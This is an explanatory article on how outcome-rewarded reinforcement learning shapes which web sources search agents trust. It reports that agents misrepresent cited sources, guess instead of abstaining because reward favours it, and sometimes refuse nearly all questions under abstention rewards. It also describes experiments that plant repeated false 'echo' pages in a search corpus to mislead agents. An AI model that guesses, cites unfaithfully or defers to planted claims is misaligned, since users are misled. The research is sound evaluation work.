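# How outcome-rewarded search agents learn which sources to trust

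## What is a search agent, and what makes a source reliable?

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by searching the web. It writes a query, reads what a search tool returns, decides whether to search again, and then gives an answer, usually with citations. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek do this when they go online, and so do the "deep research" products that write long reports. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of those four chatbots and found that the share of responses involving a web search has risen over time on every platform.

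Many developers train these agents with reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's attempts and makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. The score often depends only on the final answer. The agent still has to choose sources, so it must pick up habits for choosing them even though those choices aren't scored directly.

### The search loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of the loop. The model writes text until it completes a marked-off search query. The program around it then pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text. The model continues writing from there, and the process repeats until it writes a marked-off answer or reaches its action limit. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) describes Google's commercial agent similarly. It writes queries, reads results, looks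 for gaps in its information and searches again.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's queries, retrieved pages, reasoning and final answer. In an invented example, a user asks what year the Harrow Point Bridge opened. The agent searches for "Harrow Point Bridge opening year" and receives five results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. The first is a travel site whose snippet gives 1932. The agent opens the site, finds the same year there, and searches for "Harrow Point Bridge opened 1932". Three more pages repeat the year. The agent stops, answers "1932" and cites an online encyclopedia that appeared in the results. It never opened the fifth result from its first search, a scan of the county engineer's report, which records that storm damage delayed the opening until spring 1933.

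Six points in the process could have affected whether the engineer's report was included in the answer. One is the wording of the query. Nearly 80% of the user prompts that Amani and colleagues examined had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so the agent chooses which part of the question to send to the search engine. It also adds words, some of them from results it has already read. The agent added "1932" to the second query this way, and searching for a year tends to return pages that contain it.

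The search engine then ranks the pages, and the agent cannot control the ranking. Amani and colleagues found that each platform's engine returned a limited number of results and favoured particular domains.

Next the agent picks a page to open, with little information about each one. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, the search tool supplies ranked titles, addresses and snippets. Opening a page may not reveal much more. In the agent built for *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second, smaller language model reads the page and gives the agent a brief answer to its query. The agent sees the page's author, date and footnotes only if that answer includes them.

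Deciding when to stop searching matters as much as deciding which pages to open. Designers cap searches (Wan and colleagues allow ten turns), but agents often finish well before any cap. In the donated conversations, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok.

The agent still has to choose which page to believe and which to cite, and these may not be the same page. When pages disagree, the agent settles on one of them, or on what it remembers from training, without any visible sign of that choice. Its citations are visible, but they are an imperfect record of what it relied on. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a study of citations across AI search products, cautions that a displayed citation may not mean the source materially supported the answer. Amani and colleagues also found that some claims relied on search results that the answer never cited.

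### Reinforcement learning and its graders

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a training question, often several times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the text of high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts less probable. One common method, GRPO, reinforces the attempts that score above the average of their group. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce example trajectories that people or other models have produced.

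Jin and colleagues write the goal of the training as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where x is the question, y is the trajectory and r is the reward. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model: KL measures how far the two models' output probabilities have diverged, and β sets how heavily that counts.

Everything then depends on r. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also pays for intermediate steps, such as finding a piece of evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey of the field, write the outcome reward as

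R(q, τ) = g(ŷ(τ), y*)

Here q is the question, τ the trajectory, ŷ(τ) its final answer, and y* the gold answer, which the grader treats as correct. The function g compares the two answers. The reward depends on the trajectory only through its final answer, so an agent that read the engineer's report and an agent that guessed would earn the same reward for "1933". Yet Li and colleagues list "which evidence to trust" among the decisions that deep research requires an agent to learn. Presumably the hope is that agents develop good judgement about evidence because it leads to right answers.

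The simplest of the three common kinds of grader is a string-matching rule. Jin and colleagues reward only an exact match with the gold answer. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer rule that gives partial credit for shared words. This is the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. If the gold answer is "spring 1933", the wrong answer "spring 1932" scores 0.5 and the right answer "it opened in 1933" scores 0.33.

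Because of oddities like that one, Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with the second kind of grader, a language model acting as judge. They used a cheap model to decide whether each answer was correct, and the resulting agent did substantially better on their tests. Such a judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the gold answer. It can also work without the sources. The judge that Song and colleagues use to evaluate their finished agent, for example, receives only the question, the gold answer and the predicted answer.

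Open-ended tasks have no single gold answer, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training on both open-ended tasks and tasks with reference answers, where a reasoning model grades responses against the rubrics or answers. If a rubric includes criteria about sources, the reward could depend directly on the sources a response uses.

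*Search-R1* and *R1-Searcher*, both from March 2025, were early open recipes for training search this way. In *Search-R1*, Jin and colleagues trained small Qwen models (3 and 7 billion parameters) on question-and-answer sets, with three retrieved passages per search. Their best 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 43.1% exact matches over seven test sets, against 30.4% for a model of the same size that received retrieved passages along with the question. The training calculation covers only the text the model writes and leaves out the retrieved passages. In *R1-Searcher*, Song and colleagues used two stages. The first rewards the model for searching, whether or not the answer is right, and the second rewards word overlap with the gold answer. They call both stages outcome-based, though the first rewards an action rather than an outcome.

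In both projects, the agents searched a copy of Wikipedia during training. They could learn which passage answers a question, but had almost no opportunity to learn that one website deserves more trust than another. Some later projects, including that of Wan and colleagues, train agents on the live web, where they have that opportunity.

Current agents usually go through several kinds of training. Among the recent open agents summarised in *HyWe* (2026), QUEST-35B combines mid-training (a further round of general training, here aimed at agent skills), supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with rubrics arranged in trees. OpenSeeker-v1 uses only supervised fine-tuning, on about 11,700 synthetic trajectories. Developers also give agents direct instructions. The system prompt in *ZGCM-1* tells the model to cross-check information from "credible and diverse sources". Google's *Deep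 Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) reports a focus on teaching the agent to consult varied sources and weigh conflicting evidence, but does not describe the reward used. A finished product's preference for certain sources may therefore come from its reward, its example trajectories, its instructions or its search engine, and observing the product is not enough to separate their effects.

### Four properties of a source

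Calling a cited page "reliable" can mean at least four things: the page is authoritative, meaning its publisher has the standing to establish facts of this kind; its claim is true; it is independent of the other pages cited; or it supports the sentence that cites it, which is called citation support. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold, as the bridge example shows.

| Property | A case in which it alone fails |
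|---|---|
| Authority | An anonymous hobbyist's page gives the correct year, taken from the hobbyist's own dated photograph of the opening, and the answer reports it accurately. |
| Truth | The county's official register contains a clerical error, and the answer repeats the wrong year exactly as the register gives it. |
| Independence | Two respected newspapers print the same correct agency report, and the answer cites them as two confirmations. |
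| Citation support | The answer gives the correct year but cites the engineer's page on the length of the bridge, which has no opening date. |

A source's authority depends on the question. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) score each cited source on a grid of subject areas and publication types, because a personal blog may be adequate for a cooking question but unsuitable for a medical one. They note that two answers to the same medical question can look identical even when one cites a government health agency and the other a wellness blog.

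Seo and colleagues also provide some evidence that these distinctions matter in practice. Of 761,495 citations from ten models, 27.1% used a type of source unsuited to the subject, 30.6% misrepresented their source, and 5.1% used a source whose purpose didn't fit the user's need. All three failures occurred together in 0.42% of citations, about the share expected if they were unrelated. Across models, more suitable sources even went with less faithful citations. GPT-5 used the wrong type of source in only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku's figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A language model did the scoring, though the researchers checked samples against human annotators and found good agreement. Their measures correspond to authority and citation support, but don't cover truth or independence.

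The gold answer can also differ from the truth. OpenAI found that its ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while its o3 model with browsing scored 95.4%. When OpenAI inspected the results, it found that some of the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading, including cases where Wikipedia may be wrong. In the bridge example, a question-writer who took the gold answer from the encyclopedia would have set it to 1932, and the agent that read the engineer's report would have lost the point.

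*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) defines independence by the evidence root, the original source to which a page's support for a claim traces back. The number of websites is therefore a poor guide to independence. Reposts share a root, and so do two articles based on one press release. Two reporters who each interviewed witnesses to the same event have different roots, since either could catch the other's mistake. The three pages where the agent found "1932" repeated may all have copied the travel site, in which case they are echoes, pages that restate a claim without adding evidence.

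### Unreliable sites and unreliable results

The four properties describe pages the agent ends up citing, but the set of results it chooses from can also be unreliable. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, distinguish unreliable websites, such as scam sites, from unreliable search results, where manipulation, selective ranking or outside incentives have shaped what the search tool returns. Their example is a sponsored page that is accurate and useful but ranks high because somebody paid for the position. The list as a whole may still mislead, and an agent that checked each site separately would miss the problem. To notice it, the agent would have to consider what the list left out, perhaps by searching again in different words.

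With a string-matching grader, the formula partly shows which of these properties are rewarded when an agent is trained on task success. A page helps the agent earn reward if it leads to the gold answer, regardless of who published it or where they got the information. Authority and independence would count only to the extent that they make right answers more frequent, and citation support might not count at all. How much authority and independence help depends on the questions and web pages the agent encounters in training, and on its other ways of reaching the same answers.

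## How can a reward for right answers change which sources an agent uses?

An outcome reward can change an agent's choice of sources even though the grader checks only the answer. The agent will come to open more official records if attempts that open them succeed more often than attempts that open content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic), and fewer if the reverse is true.

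### One score for the whole attempt

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a way of training a mathematics model, gives attempt i in a group of attempts at the same question the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, training then maximises

average over the group of [(1/|oᵢ|) · Σₜ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ] − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

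Here |oᵢ| is the length of the attempt in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives token t divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. The objective favors raising the probability of the attempt's tokens when the advantage is positive and lowering it when the advantage is negative. The last term is the same penalty for drift that *Search-R1* uses.

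Every token in a search agent's attempt gets the same advantage, including its queries, its commands to open pages and its reasoning about what the pages contain.

Suppose the question is who designed the Harrow Point Bridge, and the agent makes four attempts.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches once and copies the right name from a content farm | 1 | +1 |
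| B | Searches four times and finds the right name in the county's official record | 1 | +1 |
| C | Finds the same record but mistakes the builder for the designer | 0 | −1 |
| D | Gives a wrong name from memory without searching | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Training reinforces the careless success in A as much as the careful one in B. It also makes every step of C less likely, including the queries that found the official record, even though the agent's only mistake was misreading that record. The advantages of the two attempts that reached the record add up to zero, so on balance this group does not train the agent to look for official records.

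Working out which steps deserve the credit for a result is known as credit assignment. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, prove an identity that shows what GRPO does about it. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

total advantage of the attempts that found evidence = n · p · (1 − p) · Δ / σ

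where n is the number of attempts, p is the share that retrieved a passage containing the gold answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Δ is the accuracy of those attempts minus the accuracy of the rest. The algebra holds for any yes-or-no feature of an attempt, so it can also be applied to reaching the official record. Half of the attempts that reached it were right, and so were half of the others, which makes Δ zero. A kind of source gains credit only to the extent that using it goes together with right answers. (The identity covers the total advantage. The actual change in the model also depends on how easily each token's probability moves.)

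Liu and colleagues then examined a 3-billion-parameter agent trained with the *Search-R1* recipe. Between 38% and 51% of the search tokens that led to a passage containing the answer came from attempts that ended in a wrong answer, so training was making those useful searches less likely. The agent's accuracy rose on all seven test sets, but on one of them, Bamboogle, the share of its right answers supported by a retrieved passage fell from 84.0% to 42.9% because the agent increasingly answered from memory.

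Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and the average over the seven sets rose only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%. In a 30-billion-parameter agent, the average rose from 89.3% to 92.3%. Outcome reward can therefore reduce the use of evidence, but it doesn't always. "Supporting" here means only that the gold answer appears somewhere in the retrieved text. All of that text came from Wikipedia, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the agents learned to prefer one publisher over another.

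The agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. By the end of the *Search-R1* run, about 75% of groups were like this. If the content farm and the official record both lead to the right name every time, the comparison doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

### The advantage of a short success

A and B are treated equally only before the division by length. Say A is 200 tokens long and B is 800. The factor 1/|oᵢ| then gives each token in A a weight of 1/200 and each token in B a weight of 1/800, so the decision to stop at the content farm gets four times as strong a push as any single decision in the longer search.

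*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drew attention to this bias, which favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, since a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. In the example, the bias reduces the per-token penalty on C, the long attempt that misread the record. The paper proposes a variant of GRPO that drops the division by length and by the standard deviation. In its experiments on mathematics problems, the variant made wrong answers substantially shorter.

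This bias may not matter much for search agents. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong attempts roughly balance each other within a GRPO update, so the bias has little effect. The effect is larger in GSPO, a successor to GRPO, where right attempts dominate the updates and responses tend to become shorter. Wan and colleagues improved their agent by replacing GRPO with RLOO, which doesn't divide by length, but they attributed the gain to RLOO's use of fresh attempts from the current model. Dividing by length probably adds to the push towards short searches, but agents can learn to search less without it.

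### A preference that works in training and fails in use

A larger problem arises when the training questions differ from the questions people later ask. Suppose an agent can answer either from summary pages or from official records. In training, summaries lead to the right answer 95% of the time. Records do so only 70% of the time, because the agent has to piece the answer together from several of them. If the agent uses summaries for a share s of its attempts, its expected reward is

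0.95s + 0.70(1 − s) = 0.70 + 0.25s

which is highest when s is 1. GRPO pushes the agent in that direction. In a group of 40 attempts split evenly between the two kinds of source, 19 of the 20 summary attempts would be right and 14 of the 20 record attempts. The advantages would add up to about +6.6 for the summaries and −6.6 for the records.

Now suppose that users ask about more recent, obscure or disputed matters. Summaries are right only 60% of the time on these questions, while records stay at 70%.

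| Policy | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Half summaries, half records (before training) | 82.5% | 65% |
| Summaries only (after training) | 95% | 60% |
| Records only | 70% | 70% |

Training has raised the agent's score by 12.5 points but made it 5 points worse at its job. A test on held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions wouldn't reveal the decline, because using summaries works well on those too.

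Adding some difficult questions to the training set may not be enough. If a share m of the training questions were like the ones users ask, summaries would be right 0.95 − 0.35m of the time, which is below 70% only when m is above about 71%. This calculation assumes the agent can't tell the two kinds of question apart. If it can, perhaps because the pages it finds disagree, it could learn to use records only for the difficult questions, and far fewer difficult questions might be enough.

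### What makes summaries pay

These percentages are invented, but several features of current training would tend to produce a gap of this kind.

Training material with few contradictions gives an agent little reason to learn which sources to trust. The agents of Song and colleagues and Liu and colleagues searched only copies of Wikipedia in training. Passages in a single edited encyclopedia seldom contradict each other, so an agent loses little reward by accepting the first claim it finds or treating a repeated claim as confirmed. Training on the live web removes only part of the problem. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained an agent with live search but filtered out time-sensitive questions, such as who currently runs Apple. The filter avoids gold answers that would go out of date, but it also removes questions on which an agent would lose reward by trusting an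 old page. Even a corpus with misleading repetition might not help much at first, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time, and *EchoSpec* (2026) finds that untrained agents rarely search past claims repeated in their first results.

Further searching also uses up a limited allowance, even when the reward doesn't penalize it. Song and colleagues allow eight retrievals per question, and Liu and colleagues allow five turns. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, gave no reward to attempts that exceeded a limit on tokens or tool calls, and their agents made fewer tool calls early in training as they learned to stay within it.

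An extra check can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If answers from summaries are right 95% of the time, a check can correct at most the remaining 5%. Even a check that corrected all of those would lower the expected reward if it spoiled more than about 5.3% of the right answers. At 60% accuracy, it could spoil up to two thirds of the right answers before lowering the expected reward. Checking therefore adds the least reward when the training pages are most dependable, and an agent trained on such pages has little reason to practise it. Rewards for retrieval steps can also discourage checking. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) warns that dividing the evidence gained by the number of searches would reward an agent for stopping after one lucky find.

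The reward also depends on where the gold answers come from. Zheng and colleagues used four common question sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA) and note that the answers ultimately come from Wikipedia, even though their agent could search the whole web. Many sites copy or paraphrase Wikipedia, so where Wikipedia is wrong, they still match the gold answer and an accurate primary record does not. Some newer training sets avoid encyclopedia questions, but their gold answers depend on a source in a similar way. Zhang, Lv and colleagues used questions generated by automated walks through a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, so the gold answer was whatever the database contained.

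Finally, most outcome rewards give nothing for abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing is never worse, however small p is. A search agent can therefore expect more reward for copying an answer from a dubious page than for admitting that it found nothing good. In a GRPO group where another attempt is right, an abstention gets the same negative advantage as a false answer.

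In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that searched Wikipedia. Without any reward for abstaining, it declined 1.7% of questions, answered 49.3% correctly and got the remaining 49% wrong. Training it first on demonstrations from a stronger model, before the reinforcement learning, raised accuracy to 55.2%, but the agent still declined only 1.2% of questions.

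It is hard to reward abstention without making an agent abstain too often. A fixed reward of 0.05 made the agent without demonstrations refuse 99.9% of questions. Dividing by the standard deviation may be part of the reason. In a group with one abstention and three wrong answers, the rewards are 0.05, 0, 0 and 0, and the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single right answer would have got in its place. With a reward of 0.2, the agent with demonstrations declined only 23.9% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 64.9%, but it answered fewer questions correctly overall.

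### When outcome reward favours good sources

The same identity implies the opposite result when the accuracy gap is reversed. If official records gave the right answer 90% of the time in training and summaries 70%, Δ would be positive for records, and GRPO would teach the agent to use them without anyone having to define a reliable source. This is an attraction of outcome reward. A developer's list of approved sites would be crude and go out of date, whereas an agent that learns from results could discover that a hobbyist's site is excellent on old bridges but poor on medicine.

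Developers can also choose questions that agents can't answer by taking shortcuts. Li and colleagues recommend training on questions that an agent can't answer from memory or from a single page. Such questions make the agent search more widely, but combining facts from two pages is a different skill from checking one page against another.

Results from Wan and colleagues fit this more hopeful view. They compared 7-billion-parameter agents on ten test sets. Average scores ranged from 56.6% to 71.1% for agents trained on the live web, and from 18.8% to 50.9% for those trained on static or simulated webs. Learning to deal with unreliable pages might be one reason for the gap, but the agents also differed in their training questions and methods, so the comparison can't isolate that effect.

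*DeepResearcher* offers more direct evidence. Zheng and colleagues rewarded word overlap with the gold answer, penalised badly formatted output, and did not show the agent examples of how to check a source. They report that cross-checking emerged anyway. In one trajectory, the agent found the right answer with its first tool call and then kept searching to verify it. The average number of tool calls rose during training, and on the hardest questions, which required four linked facts, it was still rising after 34 training steps. This makes sense as a response to the reward, because three quarters of the training questions required several linked facts, and a mistake about one of them could make the final answer wrong.

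The evidence for cross-checking is thin. There are only a few selected trajectories, with no count of how often the agent checked before and after training. That count matters because models can show such behaviour from the start. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found phrases of self-reflection in a base model's answers before any reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues also describe their agent declining to answer when it couldn't find the answer. A refusal would normally share no words with the gold answer and get no reward, so the reward is an unlikely cause of that habit. And since the answers came from Wikipedia, a second page that agreed with the first may have been a copy rather than independent evidence.

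Zhang, Lv and colleagues made the kind of comparison that *DeepResearcher* lacks. They first trained agents on demonstrations and then applied GRPO with only an outcome reward, using live web search. To measure thoroughness, they broke each question into the separate facts that a full solution would have to establish, about ten per question. A language model then judged whether the cited pages supported each fact and whether the supported facts formed a chain leading to the answer. On questions that all the agents could finish within the normal length limit, outcome training had these effects on the 30-billion-parameter agent:

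| Average per question | Before outcome training | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Facts supported by cited pages | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Supported facts connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The number of tool calls fell early in training, recovered slightly, then kept declining. In the researchers' case studies, the agent settled on an answer that fitted the last few clues in a question without checking the others. Dividing each response's loss by its length can't explain this, because their version of GRPO gave every token in a group the same weight.

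The shortcuts worked at the length limit used in training, where accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, rose from 12.2% to 16.0%. When that limit was doubled, the agent scored 20.5% before outcome training and 18.9% after it. Outcome training still helped slightly at the longer limit on two of the other three tests. The drops in the table are also modest, and they concern thoroughness and citation support rather than the authority of the publishers. Still, this comparison of the same agent before and after outcome training is evidence against the idea that such training reliably teaches an agent to check. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes excessive trust in early snippets as a common failure of small agents trained with GRPO.

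The two projects may differ mainly in where their agents started. Zheng and colleagues started with a general-purpose model that had seen no demonstrations of long searches, so more searching probably brought more right answers. Zhang, Lv and colleagues started with an agent that had already learned to search at length from a stronger model's demonstrations, and it may have been searching more than it needed to earn the reward. On this reading, outcome training moves an agent towards the amount of checking that earns reward on its training questions, so it can increase checking in one agent and reduce it in another.

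## Does reinforcement learning make agents follow repeated claims over primary evidence?

An agent that trains on a clean copy of Wikipedia loses little by believing the first claim it finds. In *EchoSpec* (November 2026), Shihao Yang, Can Zeng and Xinzhe Li of Tsinghua University tested how such agents behave when several pages repeat a false claim but the passage with the right answer is still available. Models followed the repeated claim even without search training, and rewarding right answers did not stop them from doing so. The evidence that this training makes the problem worse is weaker than the paper suggests. There is much stronger evidence that the training stops agents from declining to answer.

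### Adding echoes to Wikipedia

Yang and colleagues gave the agents 21 million Wikipedia passages to search, with three results per query and at most four searches per question. Their 1,114 test questions require linking facts from different articles. One asks what year the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The article on Flannery names William Randolph Hearst, and the article on Hearst gives the year as 1887. Yang and colleagues treat the passage that states the answer, here the one about Hearst, as the primary evidence, although it comes from an encyclopedia and not a record from the time.

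A language model then wrote short pages, called echoes, that gave a wrong year, 1890, without any support. The researchers added one, three or eight echoes, each worded differently, and left the original articles in place. They measured deference, the share of questions that an agent answers correctly on the clean corpus but answers with the false claim after the echoes are added.

On the Hearst question, the released Search-R1 agent searched for "William Flannery architect for", received three echoes, and answered "1890" without looking up Hearst. The echoes probably rank high because they mention Flannery, Hearst and publishing together, while the Hearst article covers only the second half of the question. If all eight echoes outrank the real articles and the search tool never returns the same passage twice, they fill the first two sets of results and two of the three places in the third.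 If the tool does repeat passages, the echoes can fill every set.

Eight echoes of a false answer overturned 58–73% of previously right answers across five models without search training and seven released agents. A single echo overturned 29–48% of right answers for three Qwen models and Search-R1. *DRNOISE* (2026) likewise finds that research agents don't consistently check the records when one plausible document states a false answer. Given eight echoes, a 32-billion-parameter model deferred to them on 63% of questions, about as often as a 7-billion-parameter model (61%).

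The researchers also added echoes of the true answer, changing only the answer in the text. Eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. In both cases, Search-R1 went from 2.49 searches per question to about 1.9. Following a repeated claim therefore greatly improves accuracy wherever repeated claims are usually true, as they are in most training material.

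It isn't obvious that an agent should believe one passage over eight. The agents see no publisher or date, and nothing in the corpus proves that 1887 is right. The best reason to prefer the Hearst article is that it explains the year (Hearst's father gave him control of a newspaper), while the echoes give theirs without explanation. The experiment therefore tests whether agents look for the support behind a claim, not whether they prefer reputable publishers.

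### Finding the evidence and believing it

Yang and colleagues split the results by whether the agent had retrieved the primary passage. The table covers questions that each agent answered correctly on the clean corpus. "Exact-match training" means reinforcement learning with the *Search-R1* recipe.

| Agent (7 billion parameters) | Echoes | Retrieved the primary passage | Deference if retrieved | Deference if missed |
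|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| Base model | 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| After exact-match training | 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% |
| After exact-match training | 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |

With a third agent included, agents at eight echoes deferred to the repeated claim 25–34% of the time when they had retrieved the primary passage and 70–85% of the time when they hadn't. The researchers conclude that search agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that the problem is finding it.

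The split supports the point about finding evidence better than the point about weighing it. An agent that still gives the false answer a quarter to a third of the time, with the right answer in front of it, isn't weighing evidence very well. The attempts that reached the passage may also differ from the others in ways that affect the result, such as having easier questions or an agent that was already less inclined to accept the false answer and so kept searching.

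A better test is to make agents search more. When the researchers required Search-R1 to search at least three times, the share of all attempts that retrieved the primary passage with eight echoes present rose from 14.0% to 29.5%. Deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%, and accuracy rose from 7.3% to 11.0%. Agents used many of the extra searches to look for confirmation of the false answer, and they sometimes gave the echoes' answer even after retrieving the primary passage. In another example, echoes named Tim Hanseroth as the writer of a song that his twin brother Phil had written. Search-R1 looked up Tim, found that he did write songs for the same singer, and gave his name as the answer.

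Raising the search limit from four to eight had even less effect. With eight echoes, Search-R1 still stopped after about two searches, and its deference hardly changed.

### Before and after training

The tendency to favour repeated claims doesn't come from search training alone. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 general-purpose models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. The models tended to prefer government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. The models saw both claims and did no searching, so the failure was entirely in how they weighed them.

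Yang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes agents more likely to follow repeated claims over primary evidence. They first report that Search-R1 deferred four to five points more often than its base model at eight echoes. But on the clean corpus, the base model answered only about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly, and Search-R1 about 290. With samples that small, the standard error of the difference is roughly four points, so chance could easily explain the gap. The paper's main results show a wider gap of about ten points. The two agents also used different prompts, and only the base model's prompt offered the option to abstain. When both used that prompt and the same search tool, Search-R1 deferred 66.0% of the time and the base model 60.1%.

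The researchers also trained three base models themselves, which gives a cleaner comparison. The table shows each model before and after exact-match training. The last two columns cover all test questions, including those the agent got wrong on the clean corpus.

| Model | Deference, one echo | Deference, eight echoes | Retrieved the primary passage, eight echoes | Right answers, eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
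| Qwen, 3 billion | 40.7% → 42.7% | 62.5% → 71.5% | 5.1% → 11.6% | 2.8% → 5.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 41.9% → 35.2% | 58.8% → 67.7% | 7.1% → 15.9% | 5.5% → 8.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 37.3% → 33.8% | 70.0% → 66.7% | 10.8% → 17.6% | 3.8% → 9.8% |

After training, deference with eight echoes rose in the two Qwen models and fell slightly in the Llama model. With one echo, it fell in the two larger models. All three models reached the primary passage more often after training and gave more correct answers with eight echoes.

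An agent can answer more questions correctly and still defer more to repeated claims, because deference is measured only on the questions it answers correctly on the clean corpus. Training adds questions to that set, and the added ones may well need several searches, which is where stopping early does the most damage. More of the base model's correct answers may come from memory, and repeated claims would be less likely to change those.

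For the 7-billion-parameter model at eight echoes, the results split by retrieval imply that overall deference rose from about 62% before training to about 67% after. If the trained agent had kept its better retrieval but deferred only as often as the base model when it missed the passage, overall deference would have fallen to about 58%. The whole increase therefore comes from questions on which the agent never found the evidence.

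The third agent's results don't fit well with the idea that agents defer to repeated claims because they stopped abstaining during training. That agent, which trained with a penalty for wrong answers, still abstained on about a third of questions when the evidence was missing from the corpus. Yet when echoes were present and it missed the passage, it deferred on 84.5% of questions. Perhaps agents abstain when they find no answer at all, but repeat an unsupported answer if they find one.

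Exact-match training seems to make agents better at finding evidence without teaching them to discount repetition enough. When a claim is repeated many times, training increases deference to it in two of the three models, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Why agents stop declining to answer

To test abstention, the researchers removed the primary passage and related passages that gave the answer, and told the agent it could abstain. The 7-billion-parameter base model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of exact-match training, abstention fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs. One would expect this drop, since the reward gives no credit for abstaining.

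Some of the lost abstentions were of little use, because most of the base model's abstentions had little to do with whether the answer could be found. Every model in this test abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

The option to abstain also matters during training. The released Search-R1 almost never abstains with its own prompt, which doesn't offer the option. With a prompt that offers it, Search-R1 abstained on 36.6% of the deleted-evidence questions. An agent trained with that second prompt abstained on only 1.4%. Training can discourage abstaining only if the agent tries it, so Search-R1 may still abstain when given the option because it rarely did so during training.

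*BAPO* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) reports a similar decline in a different agent. It compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ReSearch, an agent that other researchers had trained from that model using GRPO and a reward for correctness. Both had the same instruction to say "I don't know" when they couldn't solve a question. On 80 questions, the original model said this 15 times and ReSearch about 3 times. Right answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong answers from 32 to about 36, so the increase in right answers was about twice the increase in wrong ones.

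Reinforcement learning can make models abstain less even when they have no search tool. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on mathematics problems. One 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarding refusal on them raised that rate to 85%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary school problems from 90% to 85%. The model trained this way also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions. The tests included no answerable factual questions, so it is unclear whether the model had become too cautious outside mathematics.

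The same fix is less dependable for search agents. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, an agent trained without demonstrations declined to answer 52.2% of test questions. An agent that had first learned from a stronger model's demonstrations declined 1.8%.

Their own method, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for abstaining on each question. It first measures how often the model answers the question correctly, p, treating anything below 5% as 5%. The basic reward for abstaining is then

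1 − p^γ

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1, and smaller values encourage the agent to answer. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.02 on a question that the model gets right 90% of the time and about 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. During training, the method lowers the reward if the agent abstains more than expected and raises it if the agent abstains less.

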